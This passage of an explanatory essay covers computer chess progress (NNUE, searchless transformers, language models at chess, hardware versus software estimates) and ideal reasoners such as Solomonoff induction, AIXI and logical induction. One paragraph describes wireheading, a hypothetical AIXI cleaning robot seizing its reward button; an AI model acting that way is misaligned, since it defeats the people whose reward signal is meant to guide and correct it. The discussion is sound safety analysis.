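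Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, the first full release with NNUE, was about 130 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 11. Some of that gain came from other changes. In the forum thread *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020), Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the rival program Komodo, guessed without measuring that the old version would have to run three to four times as fast to match the new one.

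For a while, Stockfish used both methods. The wiki article *Stockfish NNUE* describes a version that gained another 20 points by switching to the faster hand-written formula when one side was well ahead in material. By August 2023 the hand-written formula was about 250 points weaker than the network, and the developers deleted it, according to documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.

The main alternative is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design and trains on volunteers' computers. Romstad had suggested in 2017 that such a project might be possible. Leela and Stockfish are rivals, but their developers work together. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, learned from hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network. Stockfish's developers report that it gains up to 44 Elo points over version 18 and regularly takes first place in engine championships.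 On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 could search more than 500 million positions a second, over twice Deep Blue's speed.

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero for outsiders to test, so nobody knows exactly how it would do against these programs. But Stockfish's developers measured Stockfish 14 as already at least 400 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 7, a top engine in 2016, while AlphaZero led the 2016 champion by only about 52. The strongest chess program today therefore combines a learned evaluation with a descendant of the alpha-beta search that AlphaZero had replaced.

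### Playing without search

AlphaZero and Stockfish both search when they play. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) tested how well a network could play without looking ahead. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on positions from 10 million human games. For each position, Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced about 15 billion training examples. The largest transformer had 270 million weights. It estimated the value of every legal move, and the program played the highest-valued one.

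The searchless transformer from Ruoss and colleagues reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, though its rating against other programs was several hundred points lower. It also solved difficult chess puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues argue that it could not have done this by memorising positions. Another searchless transformer, described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024), could recognise a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break down. It found the only move that held the draw and evaluated the position correctly. Search programs often struggle with fortresses because the stronger side can keep making harmless moves beyond any depth limit.

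These results show that a program can play good chess without searching during the game, but they don't show that it can do so without search anywhere in the process. Stockfish produced each of the 15 billion labels in Ruoss and colleagues' training data with an alpha-beta search lasting about a twentieth of a second, which adds up to about 24 years of computing. Ruoss and colleagues describe their work as distilling an approximate version of Stockfish's search into a transformer. They leave open whether a larger network could match programs that search while they play.

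Shannon's dictionary of positions would also have done all the calculation in advance, but it needed an entry for every position. A network with 270 million weights can't store 10⁴⁴ answers. It has to learn patterns that apply to positions it has never seen, and it makes mistakes where those patterns fail. In return, it needs to be trained only once, however many games it plays. NNUE was also trained on the results of searches, but Stockfish still runs a new search when it plays.

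### Language models at the chessboard

General language models learn mainly from text, which includes chess books, game records and explanations of minimax. Many can state the rules of chess and describe alpha-beta pruning, and those good at coding can write a program that uses it. But they play chess much worse than one might expect from this.

*LLM CHESS* (2025) had language models play full games of chess. Models without extended reasoning struggled to win more than half of their games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random, like the one Shannon had beaten easily. The best model reached a chess.com rating of 758, about the level of an average online player, though such models do very well on standard mathematics and coding tests.

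Maia-1100, a small network that imitates human players rated around 1100, ranked first in *ChessArena* (2025), ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was partly because of formatting. In o3's best-ranked set of games, the testers' software could not read 51% of its answers. Illegal moves were another problem. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, a reasoning model from ByteDance, chose illegal moves 8.7% of the time when it had to work out the legal moves itself, but only 0.3% of the time when it received a list of them.

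Poor formatting can't explain all the weak results. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), only 0.07% of GPT-5's answers with moderate reasoning were in invalid chess notation, though the figure for Claude Opus was 14.4%. In a different kind of test, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested models on an impossible position with a white pawn on White's first rank. Gemini 2.5 Flash pointed out the error, but GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat evaluated the position anyway, and their answers ranged from equality to a certain win for White. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Stockfish also gave the position a score.

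Being able to describe minimax is little help to a language model that has to carry it out in words. Even in the best case, a six-ply alpha-beta search examines 53,999 final positions. At 20 words per position, choosing a single move would take more than a million words. A program written by the model could do the same search in a fraction of a second. The model may therefore be able to describe a solution to chess that assumes unlimited computing power, and even write a program that works within a limit, without being able to play well on its own.

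Language models' weakness at chess comes from their training rather than the transformer architecture. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer that played at grandmaster level with far fewer weights than a typical language model. ChessArena's results also support this explanation, since Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small language model with extra chess training, ranked above the much more general GPT-4.1. It still chose illegal moves 31% of the time when it did not receive a list of legal ones. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are poor evidence of how well the newest models of 2026 play.

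### Where the insight went

AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of chess, a representation of the board as a grid, a limit on the length of games, and the typical number of legal moves, which it used to set how much it experimented. Silver and colleagues list these as its only knowledge of the game. Nobody told it that a queen is worth more than a rook or that kings need protection. In this sense, computation replaced the chess insight that programmers had spent decades writing into evaluation functions. Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" makes a similar argument about AI in general.

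But AlphaZero did not learn chess by brute force. If a training game lasted about 100 plies, its training searches covered at most about 4 × 10¹² positions, a negligible fraction of the roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. It could learn from so few because of how its designers combined the network, the search and the training. This also took insight, but into learning and search rather than chess. The same design, with almost the same settings, learned shogi and Go as well. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong.

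Knowledge of chess is still useful. Stockfish's developers choose some of the inputs to its network by hand. They added features for threats between pieces in version 18 and for pairs of pawns in version 19, and they kept search rules that rely on facts about chess, such as how rare zugzwang is. It is also hard to tell how much of AlphaZero's success came from its design and how much from computing power, because it had both a better learning method than NeuroChess and vastly more computation to train with.

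## How much of the progress in chess came from new ideas and how much from faster computers

Chess programs and the computers that ran them improved together for decades, so a list of ever stronger programs does not show which improvement did more. Programmers disagree about the answer. In the forum thread *Hardware vs Software*, a programmer of Crafty, a strong program of the 1990s, challenged the others to name any documented technique since 1995 that had made a big difference. Late move reductions are a good example of one. Another participant suggested slowing modern programs down to the speed and memory of old machines. He expected them to lose hundreds of rating points, more than better software had gained.

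Chess suits this kind of test because old programs still run, and a match shows which of two players is stronger. It also interests researchers who measure progress in AI. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), for example, cites Tom Adamczewski's *The relative importance of hardware and software progress* (2022), which uses evidence from computer chess, and an experiment proposed by Paul Christiano.

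### One program at different speeds

The simplest experiment changes the computer's speed and keeps the program the same. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of Belle against each other that differed only in how deeply they searched. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports Thompson's results from a 1991 book by David Levy and Monty Newborn. Between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, each extra ply added about 200 Elo points. A player with a 200-point advantage scores about 75% (Prost, 2012, *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*). Above 2,000 points and seven plies, each further ply added less, and Newborn later found a similar slowdown.

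Levy and Newborn estimated that a program needs about six times the speed to search one ply deeper. If each extra ply adds 200 rating points, doubling the speed adds about 77. Without alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply would need about 30 times the speed instead of six, and doubling the speed would add only about 41 points. Alpha-beta pruning, a new idea, therefore nearly doubled the gain from faster hardware, and there is no obvious way to credit the extra points to either one alone.

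### Estimates from the historical record

In a survey for MIRI, Grace found that the best chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. She estimated how much of this came from faster hardware and credited the rest to software, and each share came to roughly half. The result depends heavily on how many points each doubling of speed adds. If speed doubles every two years and each doubling adds 60 points, a figure chess programmers often quote, hardware supplies 30 of the 50 points a year. If each doubling adds 30 points instead, hardware supplies only 15. Grace describes the estimates as very noisy.

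Chess hardware and software usually improved together, so their effects are hard to separate in the rating records. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which publishes a long-running rating list, moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and the average program gained 120 points. But a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead on the list at the same time, and ratings also jumped on lists that had not changed their hardware.

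Levy and Newborn tried to confirm the Belle result with historical data. They found that the best programs gained about 200 points for each extra ply that faster hardware made possible between 1978 and 1989. Grace objects that this would mean better software contributed almost nothing in those eleven years, which seems implausible. On equivalent hardware, for example, a later version of Rybka had a rating about 200 points higher than the version that led in 2006.

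Thompson and colleagues attribute a much larger share of the progress to hardware. In their data, programs gained 37.6 rating points a year and used 38% more computing power each year. Differences in computing power explain 88% of the variation in playing strength, which leaves 12% for everything else, including better algorithms.

That percentage has the same weakness as their figure of 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, because methods were also improving. At 38% a year, computing power increases tenfold in about seven years. If new ideas added 100 points in that time, the 242 points would include those 100.

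### A modern program on an old computer

Running a new program on an old computer can separate the effect of new ideas from that of faster hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) simulated this with Stockfish 8, a 2016 version with a hand-written evaluation function. Hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish could search and ran about 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and some older programs. He then used old benchmark results to match each limit to a processor and a year.

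Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on modern hardware and about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 desktop computer. It matched Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at the speed of a 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994. Deep Blue had needed special hardware to beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke concluded that the better program was equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power.

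He repeated the test in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). This time he took Stockfish 8's rating from a public list, then played the program against a copy with half the time, that copy against one with a quarter of the time, and so on. The table shows every fourth step.

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Loss from a 16-fold slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
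| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 |

Making a very slow machine sixteen times faster adds 899 rating points, while the same speedup adds only 97 to a fast one. The estimates for the early steps come from matches of 100 games and can easily be wrong by 30 points. But the gains clearly shrink as machines get faster, which agrees with the slowdown in the Belle experiments. No single number of points per doubling can therefore apply to the whole history of chess.

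Using the new measurements, Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would reach Kasparov's level on hardware from 1997, not 1994. Ordinary programs on ordinary PCs reached that level in about 2006, so the gap was still nearly ten years.

Neither date is very reliable. Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level of 2,850 at about 83,000 positions per move, estimated by interpolation. Hippke lists a 386 processor from 1989 that examined 1,000 positions a second, or 180,000 in a three-minute tournament move. His figures therefore suggest that a 1989 computer could have reached Kasparov's level. The 1997 date seems to assume only a few seconds per move.

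Other evidence for the power of modern software is anecdotal. In the forum thread *The future of computer chess*, someone claimed that a 2020 version of Stockfish from before NNUE easily beat Fruit 2.1, a leading program of 2005, while using a thousandth of Fruit's thinking time. They called this version Stockfish 15, but Stockfish had used NNUE since version 12, so it is unclear which program played.

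### Better programs or better-adapted programs

A new program may be better than an old one at any speed, or it may mainly be better at using a fast computer. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked how much each of these contributes in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He wanted to know how much programs would improve if many more people worked on software, and an improvement that helps only on bigger computers would be a poor guide to that. He offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment with two matches:

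- The old program runs on its original hardware. How little computing power does the new program need to match it?
- The new program runs on its own, modern hardware. How much computing power does the old program need to match it?

Suppose the new program needs only 1% of the old hardware's power in the first match, while the old program needs 10,000 times the modern hardware's power in the second. The first result means that better software cuts the computing power needed for the old level of play by a factor of 100. The second includes this saving and any gain from adapting to bigger computers. If the saving is the same at both levels of play, adaptation accounts for the remaining factor of 100. The first match may understate progress, though, because few people still try to make programs play well on very slow machines.

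Leela Chess Zero is adapted to modern graphics processors, on which it competes with Stockfish. But Hippke estimated that Leela would need a 200 MHz Pentium to reach a rating of about 3,000 under tournament conditions, about twice the computing power Stockfish 8 would need.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran Rebel 6.0, a strong program from the 1990s, on a modern computer against a current version of Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. This shows that the gap was very large but not how large, since even a rating difference of 1,100 points predicts only three or four draws in 1,000 games.

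He then compared two versions closer in time, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. In very fast games, Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power to play as well as Stockfish 13. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. At Stockfish 13's level of play, better software was therefore worth about five doublings of speed, compared with about three from better hardware.

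*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts Stockfish's rating gains into computing power at about 99 points per doubling. The two versions are 379 points apart on a public rating list and 631 apart in the Stockfish team's own tests. These gaps are equivalent to 14 and 83 times as much computing power, and Hippke's direct measurement of 32 times falls between them.

Hippke also found that an eightfold speed-up gained Stockfish 3 about 189 points, which is half of the 379-point gap and 30% of the 631-point gap. He concluded that computing power explained 30–50% of the progress and algorithms the rest. This doesn't follow, because both gaps compare the programs on equal hardware and so measure only the software improvement. The percentages show how much of that improvement the speed-up could have matched, not hardware's share of the total gain.

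### Dividing a joint gain

To divide the total gain between new ideas and faster computers, an experimenter needs ratings for all four combinations of old and new program with old and new machine. Hippke's results can illustrate this if we assume that the 379-point gap holds on the 2013 processor and that Stockfish 13 gains 62 points from an eightfold speed-up, as Stockfish 8 did at the top of its range. The table shows points gained over the old program on the old machine.

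| | 2013 processor | 2021 processor |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 | 0 | 189 |
| Stockfish 13 | 379 | 441 |

The total gain is 441 points. If the faster processor comes first, it adds 189 points (43%) and the new program then adds 252 (57%). If the new program comes first, it adds 379 points (86%) and the faster processor then adds 62 (14%). Both calculations use the same four ratings.

The shares differ because the speed-up helps the old program more than the new one. Averaging the two orders gives hardware 28% and software 72%. This average, which economists call the Shapley value, is a reasonable convention for sharing credit, but it doesn't help a programmer decide whether to buy a faster processor. For that decision, a programmer in 2013 needed the figure for the old program, 189, and a programmer in 2021 needed the figure for the new one, 62.

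A crossed experiment, which runs old and new programs on both old and new computers, can show how much the effects of ideas and hardware interact, and whether a new program is better even on the old machine. Stockfish 8 clearly is, so its advantage doesn't come entirely from adapting to faster computers. But the experiment can't determine what share of chess progress came from ideas, because there is no single correct share when the effects interact.

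### Memory, ratings and test games

Hippke's first test limited Stockfish's speed but left it with a modern amount of memory, while a typical PC from 1994 had only a few megabytes. The difference probably matters little for Stockfish 8. Hippke reports that the size of the transposition table changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points, and a search of 83,000 positions can't fill a large table. His second test also used the speeds that Stockfish reached on real old processors, which include the effects of slow memory. But someone had to recompile the program for those processors, and a version written for them would probably run faster.

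The objection is much stronger against newer versions. NNUE, the network that Stockfish adopted in 2020, has about 10.5 million weights in its first layer, which take up 21 megabytes at two bytes each. Many computers from 1994 could not have held them in memory. An idea like NNUE can therefore be real progress in software and still be useless until memory is cheap.

A bigger problem is that the ratings come from different pools of players. Kasparov's 2,850 comes from games against people, while Stockfish 8's rating comes from games against other programs. Elo ratings predict results between players in the same pool, and few games connect these two pools at the highest level. A program rated 2,850 on a computer list may therefore not be an even match for Kasparov.

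Matches between versions of the same program also exaggerate differences in strength, as the two estimates of the difference between Stockfish 3 and 13, 379 and 631 points, suggest. Hippke's second test adds up twelve differences of this kind, so any exaggeration accumulates. If the total exaggeration is large, the slowed-down versions of Stockfish were stronger than the table indicates and could have reached Kasparov's level on even slower machines. An error in comparing human and computer ratings could offset this effect or add to it.

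A more basic objection is that faster computers helped people find the ideas. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, points out that better hardware lets researchers run more experiments in a given time, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. Stockfish depends on this because its developers test proposed changes in many thousands of fast games on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. *Estimating Idea Production* uses the number of Fishtest tests per day as its measure of research effort.

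Some improvements found this way are hardly ideas. In *The future of computer chess*, Michael Chaly reported that adjusting the constants in Stockfish's search alone gained about 15 points when the developers first did it reasonably well. Another participant estimated that a modern computer can test new settings for an old program 1,000 times faster than its author could. In a crossed experiment, all of these gains count as software improvements.

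Christiano had wanted the experiment to exclude knowledge that took more computing power to produce than the old programmers had, or at least to measure its effect. Testers can easily switch off opening books and endgame tables, and Hippke puts the value of modern endgame tables at about 50 points. But nobody can easily remove the effect of millions of test games from Stockfish's code. Hippke's results therefore show that the computers of the 1990s could have run much better chess programs, but not that programmers at the time could have developed them.

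### Could anyone have predicted 1997?

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. They were wrong by almost three decades. In 1967 Mac Hack, the first program to play in a tournament, had one draw and four losses against amateurs. Prost estimates its rating at about 1,500 points, more than 1,000 below the world champion's.

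In 1968 David Levy, then a young Scottish master, bet John McCarthy and others that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Thompson and colleagues quote his later remark that until 1977 no program had been good enough to make a challenge match worthwhile. In 1978 he won the bet by beating Chess 4.7, though he lost one game to it.

By about 1980 a forecaster could have made a better prediction than Simon and Newell, who had no series of ratings to extrapolate. Grace puts the best programs of that time near 2,000 points. In 1994 L. Stephen Coles calculated that they had gained about 40 points a year since 1960, and Grace estimates about 50. The table projects ratings forward from 1980 at both rates.

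| Level | Year at 40 points a year | Year at 50 points a year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| International master, 2,400 | 1990 | 1988 | Deep Thought beat Levy in 1989 |
| Kasparov, 2,850 | 2001 | 1997 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |

The agreement partly reflects hindsight, because both rates use data from after 1980. But the trend was steady enough to be useful. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump on the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years. It also describes a chart from about 1993 whose projection turned out roughly right.

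Prost suggests that ratings rose in a straight line because search depth grew steadily and each extra ply added about the same number of points. Depth grew steadily because computers became exponentially faster while each extra ply took exponentially more work. This can't be the whole explanation, since the gain per ply shrinks as programs get stronger. If hardware brought smaller gains over time, better software must have made up the difference.

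Even with a good trend, a forecaster could not have predicted the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because it depended on IBM paying for a machine far faster than any PC. Deep Blue's designers planned its hardware using a rule of thumb of 200 rating points for each tenfold increase in speed. On the Swedish list, no program running on an ordinary computer passed the highest human rating until 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902. The match's six games were also too few to prove that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov overall. A forecaster in 1980 could reasonably have expected a computer to beat the champion around the end of the century if programmers kept finding improvements at the same rate.

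## Ideal reasoners and reasoners with limited computing power

The rules of chess define what a perfect player would do, and minimax would play perfectly given enough time. Few problems outside games have such an exact definition. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not be enough for driving a car or surviving in the wild, because it is hard even to state those problems exactly. He and others therefore tried to define the best possible behaviour in a world whose rules the reasoner has to discover. Their definitions are exact, but no computer can carry them out. Other researchers have looked for a standard of rationality that takes into account how much computing a decision takes.

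### Predicting with every possible program

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict the next item in a sequence. *Solomonoff induction* considers every computer program whose output begins with the sequence so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. The total weight for a sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾,

where the sum runs over all programs p that fit x, and l(p) is the length of p in bits. The probability that the next digit is 0 is M(x0) / M(x), the share of the weight that belongs to programs that print a 0 next. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple explanations count for more than complicated ones. (Levin's search divides its computing time between programs in the same proportions.)

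Suppose the sequence so far is 010101 and only three programs fit it. The lengths here are invented.

| Program | Length | Weight | Next two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 over and over | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0, 1 |
| Print 010101, then 1 over and over | 14 bits | 1/16,384 | 1, 1 |
| Print 010101, then 100 over and over | 15 bits | 1/32,768 | 1, 0 |

The weights are in the ratio 32 : 2 : 1, so the next digit is 0 with a probability of 32/35, or about 91%. If it turns out to be 1, the first program no longer fits. The other two disagree about the digit after that, which is then 1 with a probability of 2/3.

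If a program of K bits describes how the world really produces the sequence, the method's sum always includes that program with a weight of at least 2⁻ᴷ. This limits how much worse the method's predictions can be than the program's. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) proves that the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, added up over all time, have an expected total of at most K × ln 2, or about 0.69K. For a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the expected total over a million predictions is at most about 693, which averages less than 0.001 per prediction.

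No computer can calculate these probabilities, for much the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. If one could, a programmer could write a program that calculates the probabilities for the next digit and prints the less likely one. The method would give every digit of this sequence a probability of at most one half, so its errors would add up without limit. But the method is guaranteed to have a finite total error on any sequence that a program produces, including this one. The same argument applies to any other predictor with this guarantee.

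A computer can still approximate M(x) from below. It runs all the programs side by side and adds a program's weight to a total when the output matches the sequence. The total rises towards the right value, but nobody can tell how far below it the total still is. Some programs that have printed nothing so far will print the right digits later, others will run forever without printing anything, and no algorithm can always tell which are which.

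### From prediction to action

Solomonoff induction only predicts. Hutter's AIXI uses the same weights to choose actions. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the next m cycles. Veness and colleagues write its choice of action at time t as

aₜ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) × Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾.

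Each "max" runs over the actions available at one step, and the sum after it runs over the observations and rewards that might follow. "Arg max" picks the action with the highest value. The last sum runs over every program p that would produce the whole history, past and hypothetical, in response to those actions. The formula works backwards from the last step, like minimax, but AIXI averages over all replies according to the weights instead of assuming the worst one.

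Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. So far it has pulled only the left one, which gives a reward of 1 each time. Two programs fit this history. Program A is 10 bits long, and in it the right lever gives no reward. Program B is 12 bits long, and in it the right lever gives a reward of 3. A's weight is four times B's, so A has a probability of 0.8 and B has 0.2.

- With one pull left, the left lever pays 1 and the right lever pays 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average. AIXI pulls the left one.
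- With ten pulls left, staying with the left lever pays 10. If the agent tries the right lever first, it can stay there if B is correct and collect 30, or return to the left lever if A is correct and collect 9. The average is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 9 = 13.2, so AIXI tries the right lever.

Nobody had to add a rule about when to experiment. AIXI experiments whenever the information is worth more than it costs.

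Hutter says there are strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". The lever example suggests some caution. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in another language B might take 20 bits. AIXI would then try the right lever only if it had more than 512 pulls left. If the right lever really paid 3, an agent with fewer pulls would never find out. The guarantee about prediction errors doesn't help, because it covers only the actions the agent takes.

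### Versions of AIXI that stop

AIXI is uncomputable because it contains Solomonoff's sum. Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only agent programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps to choose each action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will receive. AIXItl runs all the programs that are proven never to overestimate this reward, and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. According to Hutter, AIXItl is superior to any other agent within the same limits of time and length.

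AIXItl takes about t × 2ˡ steps to choose each action, so it beats its competitors by using 2ˡ times as much computing as any of them. If t is one second of computing and l is only 100 bits, or about 12 characters, each action takes about 4 × 10²² years.

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, the first approximation of AIXI that a computer could usefully run. They replaced both halves of AIXI's formula. To plan, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero later did, instead of going through every possible future. To predict, it replaces the set of all programs with a much simpler set of models called context trees.

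A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits. For each recent pattern, it counts how often a 0 and a 1 came next. If a 0 followed the pattern 01 eight times and a 1 followed it once, the estimated probability that a 0 will follow 01 again is (8 + ½) / (9 + 1) = 0.85. A tree can use more of the preceding bits after some patterns than after others. Larger trees get less weight, as longer programs do in Solomonoff's sum.

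There are 458,330 different trees that look back at most five bits. For 96 bits, which most of the tests used, the number of trees has about 10²⁸ digits. The agent can still average over all of them exactly, using a recursion described in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010). At each point in the largest tree, it calculates

P = ½ × (probability without looking further back) + ½ × (P₀ × P₁),

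where P₀ and P₁ are the same quantity for histories in which the next bit further back is 0 or 1. A new bit of experience changes only the points along one path, so the update takes about 96 steps instead of one for each tree. Like Bouton's rule for Nim, this gives an exact answer without brute force, but only because the designers first gave up most of the possible programs.

The researchers tested the agent on nine small tasks, using a computer with eight processor cores. The agent received only observations and rewards, not rules. In tic-tac-toe, for example, it had to discover from penalties that it could not play on an occupied square. In Tiger, one of two doors hides a pot of gold worth 10 points, and the other hides a tiger that takes away 100. Listening takes away 1 point and gives the right answer 85% of the time. Not counting the points lost by listening, opening a door after listening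 once loses 6.5 points on average, while opening one after two results that agree gains about 6.7. The agent therefore has to learn to listen more than once before opening a door.

Veness and colleagues call their results encouraging, and the agent's computing time per step does not grow with experience. But the largest task, a version of Pacman in which the agent cannot see the maze, shows how much generality the approximation loses. Each step of the game takes 26 bits to record, so the 96 bits of history that the context tree uses cover less than four steps. A context tree of this size can't store a map of the maze, although a short program could.

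### What AIXI leaves out

Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI would have two limitations as a model of rational action. First, it is separate from the world it acts on. Hutter describes the agent and its environment as two machines that exchange messages on shared tapes, each with a work tape the other cannot reach. Real agents run on hardware that is part of their environment. A robot based on AIXI might learn that its camera goes dark after certain actions, but the formula assumes that the robot will keep choosing the best action whatever happens. It cannot represent the possibility that damage to the robot's computer would change how the robot makes choices. Second, AIXI cannot be one of its own hypotheses, because it considers only computable worlds and is not computable itself. In a game between two copies of AIXI, neither would have an exact model of the other.

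AIXI's other limitation is its goal. In chess, the rules and the final position determine who has won, but AIXI tries to maximize a reward, which is a number it reads from its input tape. Suppose AIXI controls a cleaning robot, and people reward it by pressing a button whenever a room is clean. One program in the sum gives the reward for a clean room, and another gives it for a signal from the button. Both fit the history until the robot finds a way to take control of the button. As with the levers, the second program needs only a modest weight to make this worth trying, because the robot could then collect the highest reward at every later step. AI safety researchers call this *wireheading*. More computing power would not prevent it, because the formula ranks this plan highest.

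### Knowing the rules without knowing the result

AIXI is uncertain about which program describes its world, but never about what a given program would do. Standard probability theory likewise assumes that every reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. If A implies B, the reasoner must consider B at least as probable as A, even if it hasn't noticed the implication. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the problem of *logical omniscience*.

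*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with a computer that prints one of two answers. The answer might depend on a hidden coin toss, which no amount of thought will reveal, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which a person can find out by calculation alone. Probability theory handles uncertainty about the coin well but doesn't allow for uncertainty about the digit. If the digit is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

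The rules of chess also determine whether White can force a win. A reasoner who is certain of the rules must therefore be certain of the result, as Shannon's Mr. A and Mr. B were. Real players know the rules and still don't know the result. It would be strange to call them irrational, since nobody could do the calculation.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that a theory of knowledge has to consider how hard questions are to answer. He borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, because the product equals (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9. The same people may be unable to name the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers contain the same information. A list of the facts that someone knows can't explain the difference.

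Aaronson suggests treating much of this knowledge as knowing how to answer a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. People know a fast method for multiplying any two numbers, but not one for factoring any number. He applies the same idea to the largest prime known in 2011, 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than that" also identifies exactly one number, and a program could find it, but no mathematician would say that the number is known. Aaronson's explanation is that a fast method is known for writing out the digits of the first number but not for finding the second.

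This way of describing knowledge avoids omniscience, because a reasoner can know how to do everything that follows from a set of basic abilities without being able to do everything. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed such abilities for calculation, including adding, multiplying, using one method's output as another's input, and repeating a method a limited number of times while its output stays short. The methods built from these abilities are exactly the polynomial-time ones. Raising one number to the power of another is not among them, because just writing down the answer can take exponential time.

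Aaronson discusses three objections:

- The account doesn't explain how someone learns a new method. He accepts this, but says that it still explains some ignorance, since there may be no fast method to learn.
- One question can belong to many families. Deciding whether a large number is prime is hard for people in general but easy when it ends in 0. Someone asked about 432,150 therefore has to notice which family it belongs to.
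- The account covers only questions that can grow without limit. It explains why nobody can play perfect chess on boards of every size, but the ordinary board needs only a fixed number of steps, which Aaronson puts at about 10⁶⁰. He replies that results about growth are usually a good guide to practical difficulty, and deserve trust until someone shows otherwise.

The reply to the third objection is weak for chess, because the same kind of result holds for checkers, which Schaeffer's team solved. A better explanation of why nobody knows the result of chess is that every known method of finding it takes an enormous number of steps on the ordinary board. Aaronson claims only that complexity theory solves the problem of logical omniscience in the limiting case of ever larger questions. He does not think it has come close to solving the problem as a whole.

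### A market in unproven statements

A mathematician may think an unproven conjecture is probably true and become more confident when someone proves a related result. Garrabrant and colleagues, who worked at MIRI, wanted a theory of how such probabilities should change as a reasoner thinks for longer. They describe the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Every day a slow process of deduction proves more theorems, and traders buy and sell shares.

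The prices meet the *logical induction criterion* if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An efficient strategy is one that a program can work out in polynomial time. Prices that keep making the same kind of mistake would give such a trader an opening:

- Suppose the market prices both "this program returns 0" and "this program returns 1" at 60 cents. A trader can sell a share of each for $1.20 and will owe at most $1, because the program can't return both.
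- Suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stays at 20 cents as n grows. About one share in ten pays out, so a trader who keeps selling makes 10 cents a share on average.
- Suppose the price of one statement keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader can buy low and sell high, and make at least 20 cents each time.

The prices can contain a few mistakes like these, since only unlimited profits violate the criterion, but the mistakes must eventually stop. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every statement settles down, and that the final prices obey the ordinary laws of probability. Before they settle, the prices come to reflect any pattern that an efficient strategy could exploit, often long before deduction confirms the individual cases. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of the statement that a given digit is 7 approaches 10 cents for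 later and later digits. The prices of statements about the market's own prices also become accurate, and in the limit the market's predictions are at least as good as those of Solomonoff induction.

The algorithm that produces these prices works in rounds:

1. On day n, it combines the first n trading programs in a list that contains every efficient strategy. It cuts each program off after a fixed number of steps, limits its losses with a budget, and gives programs further down the list less money.
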